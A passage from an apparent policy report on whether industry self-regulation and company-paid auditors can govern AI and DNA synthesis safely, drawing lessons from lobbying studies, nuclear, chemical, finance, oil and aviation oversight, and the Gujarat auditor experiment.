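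Corporate Europe Observatory also complained about access to the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had expressed interest in taking part, but only the companies that provide the models were to attend dedicated workshops with the chairs, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other academics. This gave the companies an advantage, because they could explain their objections in person when other groups weren't there to reply. To show that it amounted to capture, someone would have to find provisions that were weakened after the workshops without a good technical reason.

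In July 2025 the group took its complaint about the standards committee to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to have members' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting records made public, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude AI developers and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a fair reason not to bar people with conflicts, but a much weaker reason not to publish who they work for. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. That decision was about the Commission's conduct and doesn't establish that the committee is balanced.

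### What lobbying does and doesn't prove

The number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, and industry hired 85 percent of those working in 2023. That year, 77 percent of high-level European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry. These figures are three years old and count people and meetings, not money, so they are a poor guide to what companies spend today. They do show how much industry lobbyists outnumbered others when governments began writing AI rules.

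This kind of inequality is a reason to look for capture, but it isn't enough to answer any of the three questions. Companies lobby hardest when a rule threatens them, so heavy lobbying can accompany a strict law. They also lobby against each other. In May 2026, OpenAI reportedly supported a White House order on AI that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposed. Nobody could tell from the two sides' combined spending which way it had pushed the policy.

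Research on public comments is also mixed. Tran and colleagues cite studies finding that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, disproportionately influence final rules. They also cite an analysis of 854 US rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may discuss a company's comment at length mainly to protect themselves in court. Even if a rule matches what a company wanted, officials may have reached the same view for other reasons.

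Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think US AI policy already reflected capture, though many worried about how much influence industry had. The United States was not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI, so there was little to capture.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, reaches a more alarming conclusion, describing the problem as an emergency. The researchers looked for signs of industry influence in news articles published around major AI events and found 249 instances. They identified 27 established patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

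The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Birhane and colleagues counted mechanisms of influence, and many of their instances are evidence that companies tried to affect a policy or the public debate about it. Showing capture would also require evidence, for each instance, that the resulting policy was worse for the public. News coverage is also a skewed sample, since journalists have more reason to report a fight over a rule than a technical meeting that went well. But the quiet forms of influence that might matter most for a testing standard would rarely make the news.

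### Are the rules too weak or too strict?

Some critics accuse AI companies of weakening safety rules to save money, while others accuse them of promoting strict rules to shut out small developers and those that release open-weight models.

There is decent evidence that companies have tried to weaken particular rules. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues about attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its computing threshold so that it would cover fewer models. Wei and colleagues also cite reports that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. But raising the computing threshold goes against the public interest only if the models no longer covered are dangerous, and critics already doubt that computing thresholds identify dangerous models.

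The opposite charge is closer to Stigler's original theory. Dickinson argues that rules written specially for new technologies tend to entrench established companies, because firms such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape them. Metcalf (2025) raises a similar worry about AI safety rules. Dickinson would rely mainly on general laws, such as those on fraud and compensation for harm. These laws are harder for one industry to influence, but they mostly work after the harm has occurred, which is a serious drawback when that harm could be a pandemic.

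A safety rule might act as a barrier to small developers if compliance costs the same for everyone. Suppose it costs $20 million. That is 2 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run, which a large developer would hardly notice, but four times the entire budget of a $5 million project, so the small developer running it would have to close.

That doesn't yet make the rule a case of capture. If the small developer's model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the public needs the same protection from it as from a large company's model. Anyone alleging capture has to show that a cheaper rule would have protected people equally well, or that the rule covers small models that pose no such danger. Open-weight models are the hardest case. A rule requiring developers to keep their safeguards in place after release would effectively ban many of these models, which would benefit their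 competitors but might also be justified if the models were dangerous enough.

Only three of the 17 interviews in early 2024 touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One expert thought AI developers were not yet trying to create barriers because they had yet to turn their products into successful businesses, a reason that no longer applies. Another said that barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This still makes sense for companies trying to build the most capable models, but not for the many smaller ones that adapt existing models or build specialised tools.

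The charge that developers use standards as a barrier to rivals also doesn't fully fit their recent plans. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would reportedly leave out many open-weight developers at first, whereas a company trying to burden those rivals would want to include them. The authority could still hurt open-weight developers later if large customers came to expect membership, as Aidan Gomez of Cohere seems to fear. Nobody has published the rules yet, so this concern is mostly a prediction.

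People who allege capture can have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations from companies and investors that would benefit from having no rules. Groups outside the AI industry might also try to steer a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture as an argument against a central government regulator, and adds that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, healthcare providers and others. These groups might press for rules much stricter than safety requires.

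The two charges can also be true of the same rule. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs and their competitors have to catch up. If safety requires both careful testing and strong protection against theft, and the leading companies already do only the testing, a law that required just the testing would cost them nothing, burden newcomers, and leave the models easy to steal.

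### Would mandatory DNA screening favour large suppliers?

The objection that standards keep out new companies has also come up in gene synthesis, where several members of Congress want to make screening mandatory. ARI, an advocacy group that supports a mandate, responded in a paper written with a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute. They acknowledge that a common standard could in principle raise costs for new companies and protect established ones, but give several reasons to think it wouldn't in this industry.

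One reason is the structure of the market. About four companies control much of the bulk trade in DNA, and dozens of smaller ones specialise in products such as very long or complex sequences. The bulk suppliers can all afford to screen, so they would keep competing. The specialists sell expensive products, so screening is a small part of their costs. According to ARI, the main barrier for a new bulk supplier is already the cost of manufacturing at scale.

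Another reason is that free screening software is available. A clear rule might lower costs, because nearly all the suppliers and scientists ARI interviewed said the biggest expense was uncertainty about how much screening was enough. ARI also suggests lighter paperwork for start-ups that work closely with each customer and so already know what the DNA is for.

This answer is fairly convincing for specialists but weaker for a small company that sells cheap, short pieces of DNA. Even with free software, as the paper concedes, a company has to pay experts to review the warnings, and that cost is proportionally highest for small orders. ARI also argues that the added burden would be slight because suppliers to federally funded researchers already have to screen, but that requirement has been in doubt since a 2025 executive order. And the paper relies partly on interviews with companies that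 already screen and would gain if their competitors had to pay for it too.

Lighter rules for start-ups would reduce the barrier to entry, but an exemption is safe only if the exempt companies know their customers. Established suppliers would have both a good safety reason and a commercial motive to argue against a loose exemption.

The paper says less about the opposite danger, that large suppliers would help write a mandate that was too weak. It says the government would work out the details with scientists and the biotechnology industry. If officials simply adopted the consortium's protocol, the mandate would rest on a text on which the smallest suppliers have no vote. To avoid this, a mandate could require officials to publish what the suppliers asked for, and then set the minimum sequence length, the list of dangerous sequences and the pass mark for tests themselves. Anyone could then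 compare the requests with the final rule and ask officials to explain each change.

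## What happened when other hazardous industries set their own standards?

Nuclear power companies, chemical manufacturers, stockbrokers, oil companies and aircraft makers have all written or applied some of their own rules, in most cases for decades. Between them they have tried peer inspection, a voluntary code, a private regulator supervised by the government, and company staff who act on the government's behalf. Researchers or official inquiries have examined how well most of these arrangements worked, and all four have counterparts in current plans for AI.

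### Nuclear power

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and that December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had a financial reason to act together. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. Devanney, a commentator who thinks far more highly of INPO than of the federal regulator, writes that the accident made the companies realise they were "the effective insurers of each other".

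*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other power companies for that one visit. They spent two weeks reviewing data the plant had sent in advance, two weeks at the site, and one or two more writing their report. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

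INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room, usually in November, and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

The grades also affected what companies paid for insurance, because the property insurer they jointly owned charged top-rated plants less. The insurer also required companies to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no company had ever tried to leave. INPO had a budget of $99 million in 2010, which members paid according to how many reactors they owned. It matched industry salaries, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

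INPO did not have this much influence at first. Some members challenged it in its first five years, according to slides by Wallace, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority. The decisive case was Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where INPO inspectors began reporting serious safety problems in December 1984. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO found the company's response inadequate and kept sending inspectors and letters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan to restart it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

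INPO could not have closed Peach Bottom by itself. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that INPO had no legal authority over the companies. INPO relied on peer pressure, and the NRC could step in if that failed. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry, quotes the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

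A regulator might also use an industry body as an excuse to do less. GAO looked for this and found little of it. The NRC made about 6,000 inspections a year and did not substitute INPO's evaluations for them. In 1982, however, it cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing something similar and more thorough.

The public did not learn of some safety problems at nuclear plants. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already sent the plants a confidential warning. One of these cases concerned faulty settings on pressure-relief valves at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the plants.

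INPO argued that publishing its reports would make companies less candid and more concerned with meeting the minimum requirements. This is plausible, since inspectors depend on frank answers. But secrecy makes it hard to tell whether anyone has dealt with a problem. In 1993 a project of the campaign group Public Citizen compared some of INPO's secret reports with the NRC's public ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the project found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public.

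The nuclear arrangement at least shows that an industry body can keep its findings from the public without keeping them from the government. The NRC's inspectors had to read every INPO report on their plant, though they could not take copies. An AI standards body could likewise share the results of tests for dangerous biology capabilities with the government but not the public.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth study of INPO, Rees (1994) judged the organization a surprising success. The Deepwater Horizon commission was also positive, citing far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall since the 1980s in "collective radiation accident rates". These figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO, though, because every nuclear power company was a member, which left no comparison group, and the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979.

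The lack of another meltdown is weak evidence that reactors became safer. By a rough count, US reactors ran for 500 reactor-years before the accident and another 3,000 from then to 2010. If the risk had been the same throughout, a single meltdown would have had about a one in seven chance of falling in the first 500. Emergency shutdowns are a better measure because they happen often enough to show a trend.

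INPO also missed problems. In March 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had badly corroded the lid of its reactor vessel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to properly review relevant experience at other plants. Sharing such experience was one of INPO's main jobs. INPO's own report on Davis-Besse became public only because someone leaked it (Ideastream Public Media, 2002).

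AI companies have less reason than nuclear companies to help each other. When INPO began, most electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they did not compete for customers. Wolak and Taylor credit INPO with providing strong incentives to reduce risk, but warn that later changes in the electricity industry have created new conflicts between safety and companies' finances. AI developers have always had such conflicts. They also don't have to pay for each other's accidents.

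### Chemicals

The chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985 and reached the United States in 1989. Barnett and King found that after it started, investors in one chemical company worried less about accidents at others, but this doesn't show whether the code changed how plants operated.

Every member of the US trade association had to adopt Responsible Care. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, which specified actions for companies to take but not results to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without setting an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association each year. One of the association's board members described this approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

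*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* used emissions reports that US law requires, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They then calculated, for each plant in each year:

*relative emissions* = *E* − *E*\*

*E* is the plant's toxicity-weighted emissions, and *E*\* is the emissions expected from a plant of its size and industry. A positive result means the plant is dirtier than its peers. Without the adjustment for size, an association of large plants would look dirty even if its members were careful.

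Responsible Care members made slower progress than non-members in the main analyses. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak, though, because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and progress sped up after 1990, but almost all of the speed-up was among non-members. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed their progress.

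The study could not fully account for why companies joined, and members may have had problems that would have slowed their progress anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this with instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect a plant's pollution. One was whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. They covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. That increase is about as large as the industry's average reduction over four years.

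The method works only if these factors have no other connection with pollution. Companies that joined a trade association early might differ in ways that affect their emissions, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. But two studies with different methods found no sign that the code reduced pollution.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 accidents. Even this smaller effect would save about $180 million a year.

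These results are compatible if companies follow a voluntary code when it serves their own interests. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, halts production and may kill its staff, while ordinary emissions mostly harm other people. None of the studies tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, voluntary codes may be less effective for dangerous capabilities in biotechnology and AI. A biological attack carried out with the help of an AI model or synthetic DNA would, like pollution, almost entirely harm people outside the company that supplied it.

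The industry answered its critics partly by pointing to changes in the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokesman said a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005 members also needed certification from an outside auditor, a remedy many people now propose for AI.

Third-party certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after certification began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

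Certification may have had an effect that these results don't show. A small effect on accidents would be hard to detect, and some companies may have prepared for certification before 2005, which would reduce the apparent change. The most likely explanation for the results is that certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a management system. If a standard doesn't specify a result, an auditor can find full compliance at a plant that pollutes as much as before. A safety framework that requires only "adequate" safeguards would have the same problem.

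Responsible Care is still running. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. It gives no figures for non-members, so it can't show how much of the reduction came from the programme.

Researchers lack the data to repeat these studies in gene synthesis or AI. Chemical companies must report their emissions to the government every year whether or not they belong to Responsible Care, but no law requires a DNA supplier to report how many dangerous orders it filled. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

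### Finance

FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator, has powers that neither INPO nor the chemical association ever had. *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) traces its legal basis to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which created a framework for private regulators as an alternative to direct government control. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms.

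FINRA drafts rule changes and files them with its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them for comment and then approves or rejects them. FINRA also examines firms, investigates complaints and can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. A broker who loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Most brokers can't do business without belonging to FINRA, so they can't escape a penalty by resigning (Cato Institute, 2026).

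The SEC has become more involved over time. According to the Cato Institute, it has moved "from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room", and the government increasingly determines the rules. Proposals for a FINRA for AI with no government supervisor therefore leave out an increasingly important part of the model.

The industry pays for FINRA, but the board must have more governors from outside the industry than from within it. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually shift the board's priorities. An industry executive can also still lead the board. In May 2026, the chairman was the chief operating officer of the brokerage firm Raymond James Financial, according to FINRA (2026).

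FINRA's effectiveness is hard to measure because almost every broker belongs to it, leaving no similar unregulated brokers for comparison. Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, points out that American capital markets have done better than Europe's under centralised regulation. That is weak evidence, since the two economies differ in many other ways.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public disclosure records and found that 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, about a third of whom were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found work in the industry again within a year. FINRA therefore made offenders visible but did not keep many of them out. The study can't show whether a government agency would have done better.

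In 2026 FINRA was loosening some of its oversight. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that FINRA was moving to examine certain firms every six years instead of every four, and to resolve more problems informally. Its chief executive said the aim was the "right outcome" rather than "case numbers, fine amounts". ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026) reports that an investor advocate told the March hearing that the wider changes were a path towards "appeasement" of the industry. Witnesses generally wanted FINRA to stay independent but with closer oversight by the SEC.

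Fewer examinations may do no harm if FINRA spends the time saved on riskier firms. But the changes came during a wider push for deregulation, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether FINRA was choosing which firms to examine more carefully or just supervising less strictly.

Other critics object to the whole arrangement. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls the newspaper's argument from a year earlier that such bodies are opaque and unaccountable and exercise powers that belong to government. In September 2026, Graham Steele argued for the Roosevelt Institute that such bodies can't replace public regulation. FINRA's history does not really contradict Steele, because FINRA has always worked under a public regulator.

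In finance, the SEC set up a voluntary programme in 2004 that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The programme was meant to cover a gap that Congress had left in the law. Banks such as Bear Stearns failed to assess what a sharp fall in house prices would do to their investments. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". The Deepwater Horizon commission used this case to argue that self-policing should supplement government oversight and never replace it.

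FINRA deals with many small harms, so it can learn from thousands of complaints a year, and courts can often order dishonest brokers to repay their customers. Neither would be possible with biological attacks. FINRA's examiners also don't handle the kind of secrets that an AI body would. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset.

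### Offshore oil

The American Petroleum Institute (API) writes safety standards for the oil industry and is also its main lobbyist. The US Interior Department has turned many of these standards into regulations, so an API committee could in effect write federal law.

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the largest oil spill in US waters. The commission that investigated the disaster concluded that lobbying by the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, had compromised the safety standards it wrote. One industry representative said that API's safety proposals had increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a standard that almost every company could already meet. Because the government relied on API's work, its regulations had the same weakness.

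Federal rules had gaps around some of the most important decisions on the rig. They contained no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and they didn't cover the negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure in a well to see whether oil or gas flows in. The cement used on this well had repeatedly failed its supplier's laboratory tests.

API had also delayed a broader reform. In 1991, when the regulator was considering new requirements for how companies managed offshore safety, API asked it to wait while the industry wrote its own standard, and the regulator agreed. API published the guidance in 1993. Oil Change International, a campaign group, quotes the commission's finding that it did not even cover drilling rigs. API kept resisting mandatory safety management systems in the following decade, and the government announced them only after the 2010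 disaster.

This comes close to meeting Carpenter's three conditions for proving capture. Regulators in several countries supported mandatory systems, American rules departed from that approach in a way that saved companies money, and API worked for that outcome. The evidence is weakest on whether a different rule would have prevented deaths. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in US waters than in European ones, even though many of the same companies worked in both. The gap suggests that regulation and safety culture matter, but weather, equipment and the type of work also differ.

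API rejected the broader criticism, arguing that a single accident should not cast doubt on the whole industry, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. But the commission also based its case on 79 incidents it counted between 1996 and 2009 in which companies had lost control of a well in the Gulf of Mexico.

The commission thought the oil industry could benefit from its own version of INPO, but only as a supplement to government regulation. *BP Deepwater Horizon*, Morse's summary for the British rail industry, calls that condition "key". API would be a poor host for such a body. Slides by Ellis, a former head of INPO, list a focus on nuclear safety "and nothing else" among five reasons for INPO's success. The oil industry nevertheless set up its new safety centre within API in 2011.

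The Frontier Model Forum has avoided API's most obvious conflict of interest by not lobbying, but the companies that control its board do lobby. API's engineers probably knew how to write a better standard. The larger problem was that its members wanted cheaper rules, and a separate standards office would not change that if the same companies approved the text.

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, writes the main safety standards for aircraft, but it lets some of the manufacturers' employees check on its behalf whether a design meets them. This is closer to an AI developer testing its own model under a government rule than to an industry code.

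Delegation in aviation long had a good reputation. In January 2011 the Deepwater Horizon commission praised it as an example of government and industry "sharing" experts. Major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold, so the risk per flight fell by more than 95 percent. Jet engines, radar and better training also helped, so the improvement can't all be credited to delegation, but delegation clearly didn't prevent it.

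Boeing launched the 737 MAX later in 2011. The plane had new software, MCAS, which could push its nose down automatically and relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and none reported it to the agency.

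In practice, these employees worked for both Boeing and the FAA, but only Boeing paid them and decided their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The FAA also had less control over who they were after 2009, when Boeing began selecting them and managing them in its own unit. Before then, the FAA had appointed them and dealt with them more directly.

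Delegation was only part of what went wrong. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the MCAS software, which they could have done under almost any system. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

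A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and penalises companies that interfere with those employees' work. Congress kept delegation because the FAA lacks the staff to check every design itself. An AI regulator would face the same shortage, but the 737 MAX case suggests that it could still use developers' testers, as long as they report bad results directly to the regulator and the regulator can understand those results.

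Investigators recover flight recorders and can usually work out why a plane crashed, an advantage that AI and biosecurity lack. The two MAX accidents revealed a fault within months, and other countries grounded the plane before the FAA did.

### What the successful cases have in common

Here, shared liability means that a company must help pay for another member's failure. It doesn't include damage to the whole industry's reputation, because all five industries faced that risk.

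| Case | Sanctions | Outside inspection | State backing | Shared liability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power: INPO | Grades in front of peers, dearer insurance, referral to the regulator | INPO and other companies' staff, plus federal inspectors | Regulator can shut a plant | Yes, through accident insurance | Safety measures improved, though INPO's share of the credit is unclear and it missed Davis-Besse |
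| Chemicals: Responsible Care before 2005 | Expulsion on paper | Not required | General pollution and safety law, but nothing behind the code | No | No reduction in pollution, but fewer accidents |
| Chemicals: Responsible Care from 2005 | Loss of certification or membership | Outside certifiers | As before | No | No detectable further improvement |
| Brokerage: FINRA | Fines, bans and expulsion | FINRA's examiners, with the SEC above them | Membership practically compulsory, and the SEC approves rules | Limited, through a fund for customers of failed brokers | Many offenders identified, but repeat misconduct common, and no good comparison |
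| Offshore oil: API | Few, unless the government adopted the standard | Government inspectors and API certification | Government turned API texts into regulations | Little | Weak standards, delayed reform and a major disaster |
| Aviation: Boeing's delegated staff | FAA can withdraw the delegation | FAA reviews part of the work | FAA writes the standards and certifies the plane | No | Long improvement in air safety, then two crashes with a shared cause |

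INPO has the best claim to success, and it combined almost every recommended feature. Inspectors from outside the company visited its plants, bad grades had consequences, and a public regulator could act when peer pressure failed. INPO also had no other business that would benefit from a lax standard. Responsible Care had the weakest sanctions and the clearest evidence of failure on pollution.

None of these features seems to be enough alone. Responsible Care added outside inspection without a detectable benefit. API's standards had the force of law, which made their weaknesses more damaging. FINRA can expel members, yet many advisers with records of misconduct stay in the industry. The state had all the legal power it needed over Boeing but lacked the information it needed.

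The voluntary bodies in gene synthesis and AI lack most of INPO's features, most importantly a regulator ready to act when peer pressure fails. Based on the pattern in the table, inspections with consequences would probably help more than another written code.

Five industries are too few to prove that these features caused the results. Even if each of the table's four features were simply present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and these cases cover only a few. INPO had nearly all the features, so it's impossible to tell from its record which of them mattered. Its members were also unusual in that they rarely competed with each other and could lose their whole industry to a second meltdown.

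These five cases are well known, often because of a disaster, and a different five might suggest something else. For instance, US electricity companies also ran a voluntary programme for storing toxic coal ash, and the government held back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. Some of these companies probably also belonged to INPO, so the same managers may have taken part in both the best and one of the worst examples of self-regulation.

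## Can outside auditors remove the conflict of interest?

The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors to check their safety controls. An auditor has no AI model of its own to sell. But each company will choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor that reports serious problems may lose the client.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor expects to earn $10 million from a developer over the next five years, and that a critical report would have a 50 percent chance of ending the contract. Writing that report costs the auditor $5 million on average. A lenient report is risky too, because someone might expose it. If exposure would cost the auditor $100 million in lost business but has only a 2 percent chance of happening, the average cost is $2 million. In general, leniency pays when:

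*r* × *F* > *e* × *D*

Here *r* is the chance that a critical report loses the client, *F* is the future fees from that client, *e* is the chance of exposure, and *D* is the damage that exposure would do to the auditor.

Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately. But lenient auditors keep more clients, so they can come to dominate a market even if most people in it mean well. In AI, the chance of exposure is probably low, because a model could be more dangerous than its auditor reported and years could still pass before anyone used it in an attack.

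### The Gujarat experiment

Good experimental evidence shows that changing these incentives makes auditors more honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent the regulator a report.

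Auditors had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

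The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
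- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system. They found that 29 percent of audits there falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look believable. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, which brings the rate down to about 6 percent.

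Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, the same firms still reported more truthfully when the plant could no longer choose or pay them. The new system therefore didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell at plants in the new system. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

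The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. If plants chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements has a strong reason to invent them.

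Auditors in Gujarat had advantages that AI auditors lack. The government had set numerical pollution limits and could close a plant or cut off its electricity. A second team could also repeat a measurement within days using the same equipment, whereas evaluators still disagree about how to measure many of the risks from an AI model.

### Rating agencies and accountants

Bond issuers chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their bonds, so the agencies had the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. The US commission on the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

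Honest error probably explains some of this, because almost everyone underestimated how far house prices could fall. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the payments also contributed. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, so some people inside the agency had a more accurate view than the one it published. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with an agency paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

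US accountants largely regulated themselves until Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, collapsed in December 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work. The big accounting firms were supposed to catch bad practice by reviewing each other, but Deloitte passed Andersen's quality controls around the time of the collapse.

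In 2002 Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The board decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Congress also restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring auditors. Three former chairmen of the commission wanted a rule making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt one.

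The new board made exposure more likely, but a company could still replace an auditor it disliked. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

### The accord's undefined auditors

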